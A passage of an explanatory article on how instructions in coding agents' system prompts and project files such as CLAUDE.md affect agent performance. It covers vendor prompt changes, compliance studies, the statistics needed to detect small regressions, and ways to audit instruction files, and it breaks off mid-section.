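Sometimes the problem is the format that an instruction requires. According to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash*, when a prompt makes the model write a progress note between `<UPDATE>` tags before every tool call, the tool call that follows occasionally fails because it is malformed. Google doesn't report how often this happens, but recommends having the model put the same note in a separate function call.

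### Anthropic's shorter system prompt

By July 2026, Anthropic had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its most capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports "no measurable loss" on the company's coding evaluations. In it, Thariq Shihipar explains that the old prompt and many instruction files constrained the model too much.

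The rule on comments is the main example. The old prompt told Claude Code to "default to writing no comments" and never to write one longer than one short line. The rule was sometimes wrong, because complex code may need a longer explanation and some users want more documentation. Anthropic accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

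The new rule is itself a directive about code style, and it asks for nearly the same thing as "Follow the existing code style and conventions of the repository", one of the two instructions that did worst in Zhang and colleagues' leave-one-out test. Newer models may handle such a directive better, or it may do some harm but less than the old rule. The original 14-point effect could also have been mostly chance. Anthropic reports no test of the new rule by itself.

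The result shows that the newest models could do without most of the old prompt on Anthropic's evaluations. But Anthropic kept some of that text elsewhere, moving the guidance on code review and verification into skills and the instructions for using tools into the tools' own descriptions.

"No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the evaluations could detect, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or runs. Suppose a benchmark includes 100 borderline tasks that the agent solves half the time. Two runs with the same prompt would typically differ by about seven, so a real loss of five could easily go unnoticed.

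The measured effect of an instruction also depends on the kind of evaluation. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that the team's evaluations mainly check whether Claude can fix a bug and pass the tests, given a complete task description and the full code base. Comments rarely affect whether code passes its tests, so these evaluations can't show much about which comment rule is better. The team is adding tests of behaviour that annoys users, but Wu said they don't yet cover everything. Wu replied "We don't have complete confidence" when asked whether the team could be sure that a change to the prompt improved the output.

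The absence of a loss also doesn't show that the old instructions did harm. The one drawback Shihipar reports is that Claude had to reason more carefully when instructions conflicted. In Anthropic's own sessions, a single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", though Claude usually worked out what the user wanted.

Older models still get the full system prompt. This suggests that Anthropic thinks they need it, but the company hasn't published a comparison. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says that early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, that prompts grew longer as models understood them better, and that prompts are now getting shorter again.

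### The dispute over prohibitions

Zhang and colleagues concluded that prohibitions are safer than directives, but Anthropic is now using fewer of them. Shihipar told Willison that "do not do this" creates "a very strong impulse for Claude", which can be very confusing if the user or a skill later calls for something else. In Willison's summary, lists of prohibitions can reduce the quality of results from the latest models.

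These claims don't directly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues measured task success with Opus 4.6 and instructions in a CLAUDE.md file. Shihipar described the system prompt for Opus 4.8 and later models, and neither Shihipar nor Willison reported a measure of quality. An agent could pass the same number of hidden tests and still produce work that its users like less.

Anthropic also seems to object more to absolute rules that have exceptions than to prohibitions. Wu described finding instructions that were right about 90% of the time, such as the old prompt's directive that Claude always verify changes to a user interface. This is unnecessary when the user wants a quick change to some text. The team changed the directive to a request to run the app after larger changes, but Wu wasn't satisfied with that wording either, because it doesn't define a large change.

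OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends keeping words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. For choices that depend on the situation, such as whether to search again or ask a question, it recommends describing how to decide.

A narrow prohibition might help while a blanket one does harm, on old and new models alike, which may explain how Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic could both be right. Zhang and colleagues' most successful instruction was "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features". The words "unrelated" and "unnecessary" still allow any change the task requires. Anthropic's old ban on long comments applied even where a long comment was needed. Testing this explanation would require trying both kinds of prohibition on the same two models and measuring task success, which neither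 group reports having done.

### Instructions that go against a model's habits

Studies of compliance suggest that whether an instruction goes against the model's habits matters more than how it is written. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six constraints each, two of which were meant to go against what a model would normally do. Tang wrote the constraints as full sentences, condensed phrases or short tags such as `[!D]NO DND LIB`, which bans drag-and-drop libraries.

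Over 247 runs, the models met 97.0% of the constraints written as full sentences, 96.3% of those written as condensed phrases and 97.2% of those written as tags. These differences could easily be due to chance. The models met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints but only 90.5% of those chosen to go against their habits.

Most of that gap came from two web development tasks. Models had to put the styling in a separate file using CSS Modules, but usually wrote it directly into the page's code, which accounted for 36 of the 47 failures. One of the two tasks also required all the code to be in a single file, so no answer could meet both requirements.

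Tang then tested Claude Opus on four new tasks with eight other constraints meant to go against a model's habits. All nine failures involved a ban on Python's `urllib` library. The model avoided the library when sending web requests but used it in every run to parse URLs. It met the other seven constraints every time, so it's hard to predict which habits an instruction will fail to override.

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) studied habits more systematically. They gave 12 models 60 multi-turn coding tasks, with instructions spread over the system prompt, project files, tool and skill descriptions, and user messages, and scored compliance with 256 rules in total. To find out which rules went against a model's default behaviour, they ran tasks without the rule on nine models and looked at what most of them did. Where they lacked this evidence, they used earlier labels.

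Every model did worse on the rules that went against default behaviour. These are the results for six of the 12 models, in per cent:

| Model | All rules | Rules against default behaviour | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 5.6 |
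| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 5.9 |

The average difference over all 12 models was 5.8 points, which understates the contrast because the "all rules" column includes the rules in the next column. Those rules made up 52% of the scored cases, so the gap between them and the remaining rules was about 5.8 / 0.48, or 12 points. A stronger model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap, since Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score but one of the largest gaps.

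The main weakness is the scoring. A language model helped judge 87% of the cases, and when Huang and colleagues tried a different judge on a small sample, the two judges gave the same verdict only 62% of the time. The direction of the result looks more reliable, because all 12 models also did worse on these rules in the cases that a program alone could check. The labels describe what most of the nine test models did, so a rule might not go against the default behavior of every model in the table.

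The form of the rule also made little difference here. Models failed 23.8% of the rules that required an action or a minimum amount, and 20.8% of those that banned an action or set a maximum.

Both studies measured compliance, so they don't settle whether prohibitions raise task success. A model may follow an instruction nearly every time because it would have done the same thing anyway. In the formula, c is then high but c − h is close to zero, so the instruction has almost no effect. An instruction that goes against a habit can change behaviour much more, even if the model follows it less often, but whether the change helps depends on whether the habit was bad.

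### How far to trust the vendors' advice

Vendors can see how their models perform in many kinds of work, but they publish few figures to support their advice. OpenAI gives some for GPT-5.6. In a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66%. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size. Its advice also combines removing repeated instructions, removing examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the gain can't be credited to any one of these changes. OpenAI calls the figures "directional" and recommends checking them on one's own tasks.

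Vendors also still add instructions where they expect them to help. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* offers system instructions for Gemini 3 Pro that improved the model's results on several agent benchmarks. OpenAI's advice for GPT-6.2 includes sample instructions about coding style, such as reusing existing code and avoiding unnecessary abstraction. Deleting every general directive from a configuration file would go further than the vendors recommend.

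### Why a result needs retesting

The result of testing an instruction applies only to the model and harness tested. A different model has different default behavior and follows the instruction more or less closely, and a different harness changes the other text in the model's context. For example, a project's rule against comments repeated an instruction in Claude Code's old system prompt, but it conflicts with the new prompt if the existing code has many comments.

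It's hard to predict how a model will resolve such a conflict. In a separate experiment with nine older models, Huang and colleagues put contradictory instructions in different places. On average, system prompts, project files and user messages had equal priority, ahead of tool and skill descriptions. But only six of the nine models showed this exact pattern individually.

Anthropic can give each model its own system prompt, but a project's instruction file usually goes to whichever agents its contributors use. Provencher points out that guidance that helps OpenAI's smaller Sol or Luna models may constrain GPT-6 Astra too much. A team that uses several models therefore needs to test an instruction on each of them, and again after any model or harness update, even if nobody has edited the file.

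## Why ordinary testing misses the loss

In the best-documented silent regression so far, Anthropic added one instruction to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 after weeks of testing had shown no problem, then found that it made the agent worse. A project's instruction file is separate from the system prompt, but the model reads both in every session, and few teams can test their files as thoroughly as Anthropic tests its prompt.

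### Anthropic's length limit

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which makes it better at hard problems but also uses more tokens. To save tokens, the Claude Code team added an instruction to the system prompt before the release to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". None of the team's evaluations showed a regression. The instruction shipped with Opus 4.7 on 16 April and also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

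While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the length limit on 20 April.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks in that evaluation, or say whether 3% means percentage points. A team that removes many lines and checks several evaluations will sometimes see a drop by chance, though a drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have done less harm alone.

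The line is hard to place in the dispute over directives and prohibitions because Anthropic worded it as a directive, but it sets a maximum and requires no extra work. Perhaps the model uses the text between tool calls to plan its next step, and 25 words are too few for that. This would be consistent with Anthropic's remark about hard problems, but the company doesn't give a cause.

Two other changes had affected Claude Code in the preceding weeks:

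| Change | Start | End | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, the first of the three problems, and the company accepted this in return for faster responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* therefore isn't quite right to conclude that internal testing caught none of them. The bug did get past code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product.

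Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will give changes that might make the model less intelligent a trial period and a gradual rollout. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. Anthropic also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md so that a prompt change meant for one model applies only to that model.

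### What a project's own tests check

Most software projects have automated tests that run whenever someone changes the code. If a developer changes only the instruction file, either these tests don't run, or they check the same code as before and pass again. They can't measure how well an agent will do its next task.

Even projects that build coding agents often lack such a measurement. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that some releases of Qwen Code CLI, an open-source coding agent, passed all their automated checks but made the agent less effective or less efficient. The project had more than 300 tests, but none ran the agent on typical programming tasks or limited its token use. The study doesn't claim that better tests would have prevented every drop. Those releases changed the agent's code, which the tests at least covered, whereas ordinary tests don't cover edits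 to an instruction file at all.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Of these, 87.3% had conventional tests, but only 49.7% had anything that looked like an evaluation, a benchmark or an adversarial test. The study recorded whether such files existed, not how often anyone ran them. A team that only uses an agent, for example to maintain a web shop, probably has less reason to build an evaluation than these projects do.

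A project's tests can catch a bad patch, but that rarely leads anyone back to the instruction. Suppose the web shop's team adds "Handle edge cases", and a week later the agent writes a patch that accepts the word "two" as a quantity of 1. If a test covers that case, the patch fails and the developer asks the agent to fix it. Otherwise, the team may merge the patch. Either way, one faulty patch gives the developer no particular reason to suspect a line in the instruction file.

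### Tasks that an instruction can't affect

A team can go further and run the agent on a set of trial tasks before and after the edit. Most of those tasks may be too easy or too hard for the instruction to make a difference. If the instruction affects only discriminative tasks, then

overall effect = share of discriminative tasks × effect on those tasks

In Zhang and colleagues' screening, that share was 11.6%. A 14.3-point loss on those tasks, as large as the apparent effect of the style instruction, therefore lowers the score on the whole benchmark by only 1.7 points.

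The share is uncertain. In Zhang and colleagues' pilot runs, 26% of the tasks had mixed results, which would make the same loss 3.7 points overall. Three screening runs also can't identify every sensitive task. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance (0.9³) of solving it in all three runs. The task then doesn't look sensitive, though an instruction could still make the agent fail it more often.

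Other benchmarks have a different mix of consistent and varying results. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 test scenarios. The model passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time. Its results on the other 16 varied between runs.

If a team's real work has the same mix of tasks as the benchmark, the diluted figure of 1.7 points is the team's actual loss. The test understates the loss when the real work contains a larger share of borderline tasks than the test set, which is likely if the team chose simple test tasks that are easy to check.

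Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a regression suite, a common kind of test set made up of tasks that the agent should pass nearly 100% of the time. Teams move tasks into it once the agent has learned to solve them. Because of this design, the suite detects severe failures well but responds weakly to a modest loss.

Suppose an instruction halves the odds of success on every task. On a task that the agent solves 99% of the time, the odds fall from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and the success rate only falls to 98%. On a task that the agent solves half the time, the success rate falls to 33%. With 50 tasks of the first kind, the average number of failures would rise from 0.5 to about 1 per run. With 50 of the second kind, the agent would solve about eight fewer tasks per run.

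Benchmarks also become less sensitive as agents improve. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% within a year, so many of its tasks no longer separate good set-ups from bad ones. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed the tasks that agents had mastered.

### Variation between identical runs

An agent's score varies from run to run even when nothing else changes. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single run's score had a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. If a new instruction lowers the true success rate by 1.7 points, and the team runs the benchmark once before the change and once after, the new file will score higher about one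 time in five.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of the whole benchmark each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the median level of variation, detecting a five-point difference takes two runs, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36.

The variation begins very early in a run. In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted the same task twice, adding a method to a class in the web framework Django. The temperature was zero, and the first 93 tokens were identical. The model then looked for the class in a single file in the first run and in a whole directory in the second. The first run failed because the model put the method in the wrong place, while in the second it found the right place and succeeded. A new line in an instruction file changes the prompt before the first token, so it can send a run down a different path even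 if the line is irrelevant to the task.

Other benchmarks can vary much more. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated an unchanged agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| τ³ | 4.5 |
| OSWorld | 7.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 14.5 |
| PinchBench | 20.8 |

These figures are rough because they come from so few repeats. By contrast, scores across the five runs in *AgentLens* had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The score combines several measures, and 60.5% of its variance came from whether the agent's result passed the formal checks. Pass-or-fail results on borderline tasks therefore seem to be the least stable part of an evaluation.

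Results on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A developer testing a new instruction on that task could easily have mistaken this variation for a large improvement or regression caused by the instruction.

Even the effect of switching to a larger model can be hard to see in single runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Over 52 runs per agent, the agents' programs were clearly better on average with a larger model. But when one run with each model is picked at random, the smaller model wins 28% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent. One line in an instruction file will usually matter less than a change of model.

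The computer running the test also affects the score. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with different amounts of memory, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the normal amount. That is nearly as large as the diluted loss of 1.7 points. If a team tests the old file on one machine and the new file on a busier one, the difference in scores may come from the machines.

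### Too few tasks

Even without these problems, a small set of tasks can't reveal a small loss. The number of tasks needed for a paired comparison is roughly

n = (z_a√d + z_b√(d − δ²))² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference in success rate, and d is the share of discordant pairs. The value z_a sets the test's false alarm rate and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The value z_b sets the power, the probability of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

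The formula follows from scoring each task as +1 if the agent gains it, −1 if it loses it and 0 if the result stays the same. The average score is δ. The variance of one task's score is d − δ², or d if the instruction has no effect. Dividing by n gives the variance of the average. The difference δ must exceed the false-alarm threshold, z_a√(d/n), by at least z_b√((d − δ²)/n). Setting δ equal to the sum of these two terms and solving for n gives the formula.

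With 5% significance and 80% power, it gives these numbers:

| True difference | Tasks needed if 20% flip | Tasks needed if 40% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 67 | 137 |
| 10 points | 155 | 312 |
| 5 points | 626 | 1,250 |
| 3 points | 1,740 | 3,490 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. These figures are minimums for the exact test that Zhang and colleagues used, which Fagerland and colleagues found has considerably less power than the version the formula assumes.

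The second column matters because agents are noisy. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026), a statistics paper, points out that the test's power depends on both the difference and the number of discordant pairs. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a true gain on 5% of tasks takes 157 tasks to detect reliably. This is far below the 626 in the table because it matches a case in which no tasks flip the other way. Even in that case, a test with only 60 tasks would miss the gain 92% of the time.

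The formula also shows how dilution increases the number of runs a team needs. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, about 40% of the borderline tasks flipped between two conditions. At that rate, detecting a 14.3-point loss takes about 150 borderline tasks. If only 11.6% of a benchmark's tasks are borderline and the rest never flip, a team that doesn't know which are borderline has to run about 1,320 tasks, nearly nine times as many, to include about 150 borderline ones.

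If the 3% drop means three percentage points and a fifth of the tasks change outcome between prompts, running each prompt once on 500 tasks would detect the drop only about a third of the time. That makes it less surprising that Anthropic's tests missed it. InfoQ blames an evaluation suite that was "too narrow", which could mean too few tasks or the wrong kind. The wrong kind seems at least as likely, because the drop appeared in one evaluation from a broader set, though Anthropic's account doesn't settle the question.

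For most teams, finding 1,740 tasks that resemble their own work and have reliable hidden tests is much harder than paying for the runs. Zhang and colleagues paid about $2,000 for just over 5,000 runs. At that price, running 1,740 tasks with and without one instruction would cost about $1,400.

Someone who looks up the required sample size may also get the wrong answer. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) tried a shortcut, adjusting the result of an ordinary calculator for unpaired comparisons to account for pairing. With two widely used tools and a standard textbook formula, this gave about half the correct number of questions, in one example 515 instead of 1,028. The tools work as intended, but this mistake is easy to make with them.

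Large benchmarks can also miss small differences. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, yet Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small to detect by the usual statistical standard.

### Gains and losses in the same average

An unchanged average can hide a loss on the tasks that matter most to a team. Suppose a test set has 50 bug fixes and 50 new features, and someone adds the instruction "Make minimal, targeted changes". The agent now fixes six more bugs but completes six fewer features. The instruction looks harmless because the total is the same, but the completion rate for features has dropped by 12 percentage points, which is a serious loss for a team that mostly builds features.

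The same thing can happen when the average rises. Zhang and colleagues' agent did better overall with the most-starred community files but failed 12 tasks it had passed without them. Those losses may be mostly chance, but readers can't check whether the 12 tasks have something in common if a report gives only the average.

If scores on tasks of one kind tend to rise or fall together, those tasks provide less evidence than their number suggests. When Kotawala repeated the analysis of MMLU-Pro with its 14 subjects treated as groups, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six out of nine. A team whose 50 trial tasks all come from the payment code may learn a lot about payments but little about the rest of the shop.

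### Extra work behind the same success rate

The success rate also doesn't show how much work the agent did. Time and tokens appear on a bill, but nobody can tell from the total which line of the configuration file caused them. Mehtiyev and colleagues measured the extra work over the 732 runs of their November 2026 study of outdated instructions, in which the success rate hardly changed.

The outdated test command caused the clearest loss. With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically made 7.8 tool calls, about a third more than the 5.8 it made with the corrected command. It made more calls in seven of the eight tasks. Token use also rose, from 152,000 to 195,000, though that difference wasn't significant. In four of the tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced the same patch, so even a careful code reviewer would have seen no difference.

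This evidence covers one model and one line. The researchers call the result exploratory, and it wouldn't remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the outdated command almost as often, but its number of calls varied so much between runs that they couldn't detect any increase.

The harm from an outdated line also depends on the task. Another line gave the wrong folder for a type of component. It led both models to make about two extra calls when the bug report was vague, and almost none when the report named the faulty function. A third line gave the wrong location for a file that none of the tasks needed, and the agents never went there in 84 runs.

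Sonnet made 7.8 calls per run with the outdated test command and the same number with the line deleted, because without it Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests. A leave-one-out test would therefore have shown no harm from the line, although correcting it would have saved two calls per run.

### Why complaints are a poor alarm

User complaints may not clearly reveal a loss that tests miss. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first had trouble telling them apart from the normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations and its staff's use of the product didn't reproduce the problems either. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the reports looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. After the bug appeared on 26 March, the company needed more than a week to find its cause.

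The early complaints also can't have been about the length limit, which didn't ship until 16 April. Anthropic found that problem because it was already looking for others. Without those other problems, the limit might have stayed in the prompt much longer.

A project team has far fewer users than Anthropic, and each user sees only a few tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 64%, and a developer gives it ten tasks a week. Average weekly failures rise from 3.0 to 3.6, but the weekly number often varies by one or two anyway. The developer doesn't repeat the same tasks with the old and new configuration files, so the comparison is unpaired and needs even more data. Detecting the change with 80% power would take about 960 tasks before it and 960 after, or nearly four years of work.

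The agent doesn't usually help the developer find the cause. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, agents used an outdated path in 133 of the runs where the instruction file contained one. They mentioned the file beforehand in only two of those runs and identified the problem in their final message in 21. They never suggested correcting the file, and they didn't edit an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. They had been asked only to fix a bug, so this isn't misbehaviour, but the developer receives a working patch and usually learns nothing about the bad line.

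Complaints are even rarer when nobody is watching. InfoQ quotes a user who was worried about Claude Code handing work to a smaller model without making this obvious. The user wrote that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use and can be corrected, but in automated pipelines it is "silent until 3 tasks downstream". The same is true of a drop caused by a bad instruction, though a loss of a few points seems hard to notice even in interactive use.

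Users can also be wrong about the cause. One Reddit user reported that the brevity instructions were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limit. The user wrote a script to counteract them and found the output improved. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression after changing several things at once is weak evidence.

Some complaints are much more useful. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, the audit found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and the symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified. Few users keep thousands of sessions or have time to analyse them.

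### When ordinary testing is enough

Ordinary testing works well when the damage is large. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes to an agent often have obvious effects. The formula gives a number in that range, 28 tasks, for an instruction that lowers the success rate by 30 points when 35% of tasks flip. Anthropic adds that detecting smaller effects in more mature agents may require larger and harder sets of tasks.

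A regression suite is also good at detecting a complete breakdown. Suppose it has 50 tasks and the agent solves each one 99.5% of the time. Three or more tasks would fail by chance in only about one run in 490, so the team should look for a cause. An instruction that stops the agent from running any commands would show up immediately.

The project's own tests are enough to catch the problem when an instruction makes the agent break existing code that the tests cover. In Xu and Wu's experiment, for example, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file. A team that ran its full test suite on each patch would have caught most of those rewrites before merging, even if it took longer to identify the instruction file as the cause.

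Ordinary testing may also be enough when a developer reviews every patch and can easily ask for another attempt. A loss of one or two points matters little there, and an experiment with thousands of runs would probably not be worth running. The same loss matters more when an instruction goes to many users or guides agents that work unattended, because it affects many more tasks and fewer people are there to notice it.

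## What reading the file and its history can detect

Reading an instruction file takes minutes, while detecting a drop of a few points in the success rate takes hundreds of test tasks. A careful reader can find lines that are outdated, contradict each other or belong somewhere else. Reading can't show that a line lowers the success rate, though, so these lines are only candidates for later testing.

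An audit of this kind needs no agent runs. The reader splits the file into single instructions, labels each one as a directive, a prohibition or a fact, and then asks five questions about it:

1. Is it out of date?
2. Does it contradict another line or the code?
3. Does it repeat something the agent can see or already does?
4. Does it apply to every task or only to some?
5. Could a hook or a linter (a program that checks code for style errors and common mistakes) enforce it instead?

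The first step is to split the file into single instructions, because one line can hold several. "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features" contains two prohibitions, and a team may want to keep only one. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) split files by their formatting and then by sentence, and counted each single command as one instruction. The median file held 39 instructions by that count.

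The label should reflect what the line does, even when its grammar suggests something else. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* separates rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions of the code. "Use `print()` for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it belongs with the descriptions because a reader can check it against the code.

### Lines that no longer match the code

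File and folder names are the easiest facts to check, because a program can look for them. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of paths in 3,346 open-source projects. They couldn't find about 5% of the paths, but estimate that only 2.2% of the mentions were real errors, so more than half of the paths flagged as missing were probably false alarms. READMEs in the same projects had an error rate of 3.5%. When a code change made a mention wrong, developers corrected the mention 61% of the time, usually in the same commit.

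Rules about code structure were less accurate. Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 dependency rules, which forbid one part of a program to import another. The code already violated 33 of them (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed violated. These rules often describe the structure a team wants, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a reason to change the rule. It still matters, because agents tend to follow the file even when the code contradicts it.

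Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched instruction files for outdated names of functions and other code elements. Their tool flags a name if the code contained it when the instruction file was first committed but no longer does. It misses names added to the file later. The tool flagged at least one name in 23.0% of 356 projects, and 32 of the 50 cases that one author inspected were genuine. The search is simple enough to run on every change to the code.

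A file's age is a poor indicator of its accuracy. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), files that had stayed the same through more commits had no more broken references than others. It makes more sense to check a line when the code it describes changes. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a tool that does this by comparing recent commits with a list of which documents cover which parts of the code. If a part has changed and its document hasn't, the tool warns the agent at the start of the session. An outdated document had once led an agent on that project to calculate combat damage with code the developers were phasing out, and the result looked correct until someone tested it.

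An outdated line has no effect on tasks that don't involve it. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, agents used the wrong component folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function. Someone reading the file can find the wrong folder but has to guess how often tasks will lead an agent to it.

### Looking for contradictions

A file with *n* instructions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict. A person can check the 45 pairs in a file with ten instructions, but Chakrabarti's median file has 39 instructions, which make 741 pairs.

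In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) split Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each one by topic and by type, such as mandate or prohibition. Only blocks that share a topic and have types that can clash need to be compared. For five kinds of problem, this cut about 15,680 possible checks to between 100 and 200.

The analysis found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions, in which one part of the prompt told Claude to "ALWAYS use" its to-do list tool and the instructions for commits and pull requests banned it. Another 13 were rules that appeared two or three times in slightly different words. These duplicates do no harm at first, but they can conflict later if someone edits one copy and forgets the others.

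Mason judged that a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems without a language model. Mason had already labelled those problems by hand, however, and didn't show how many false alarms such a program would raise. Mason also had several language models read three vendors' prompts and note anything interesting. They produced 152 findings for $0.27 in fees, not counting one model used through a subscription. In a correction published in October 2026, Mason says that nobody recorded a human verdict on each finding, so the number of real problems among them is unknown. Mason also didn't measure whether any of the conflicts made Claude fail a task.

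### Six configuration smells

Programmers use "smell" for a visible sign of a likely problem. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* lists six for instruction files, drawn from 14 articles by companies and experienced developers. The researchers looked for these smells in the files of 100 popular projects, detecting two by counting lines or commits and the other four with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One author reviewed every case the model flagged.

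| Smell | What it means | Files flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | A rule that linters or formatters normally enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 | not reviewed |
| Skill leakage | Instructions that only a few tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two lines that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | No changes since the file's first commit | 24 | not reviewed |
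| Blind reference | A pointer to a document with no explanation of its purpose | 16 | 14 |

The study reports at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files, but that count includes false alarms. The model was good at spotting style rules but poor at spotting contradictions, and only 57% of the contradictions it flagged were real. The author reviewed only the flagged cases, so nobody knows how many smells the model missed.

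More importantly, the study didn't test whether any smell affects an agent's work. Context bloat is a doubtful warning sign, because McMillan found no drop in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines. Init fossilization is also doubtful, since a file can stay unchanged and still be accurate.

Lint leakage and skill leakage are more useful, because they suggest a better place for the line. Most of the misplaced instructions in the skill leakage cases were about testing (10 of 29) or workflow (8). The file for quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, contained a five-step procedure for adding an operating system. Few tasks need that procedure, so it would fit better in a skill.

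A linter or hook can also check that the agent followed a rule, while an instruction file, as McMillan points out, has no built-in way to do so. *Still Manual?* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to turn written coding standards into linter settings. But before deleting a style rule, the reader should check that the project runs a linter that covers it. Gemini was given only the instruction file, so it couldn't check this.

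The study does not define a smell for lines that repeat what the agent already knows. Anthropic recommends leaving out anything Claude could learn by looking at the project and using most of the file for unexpected conventions, such as a rule that all type definitions go in one file. A reader can judge what the code makes obvious, but it's much harder to judge what the agent does by default, because that changes from model to model.

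Claude Code can do part of this audit itself. Its `/doctor` command has looked for unused skills, duplicate text in CLAUDE.md files and slow hooks since 8 July 2026, according to mcp.directory's *Claude Code /checkup*. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also checks the installation, the settings and how much context they use, and makes changes only after the user confirms them. Anthropic built its advice for the newest models into the command and recommends using the command to trim instruction files. The announcement doesn't report how often the command's suggestions are right, or whether agents complete more tasks after a clean-up.

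### Checking instructions against past commits

A project's history can show whether agents have followed an instruction. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested this on 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 projects. They turned instructions into small scripts that inspect a commit and return yes or no. For example, the script for an instruction to use camelCase for method names checks the method names in the files the commit changed.

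Most instructions dropped out before the researchers could check them:

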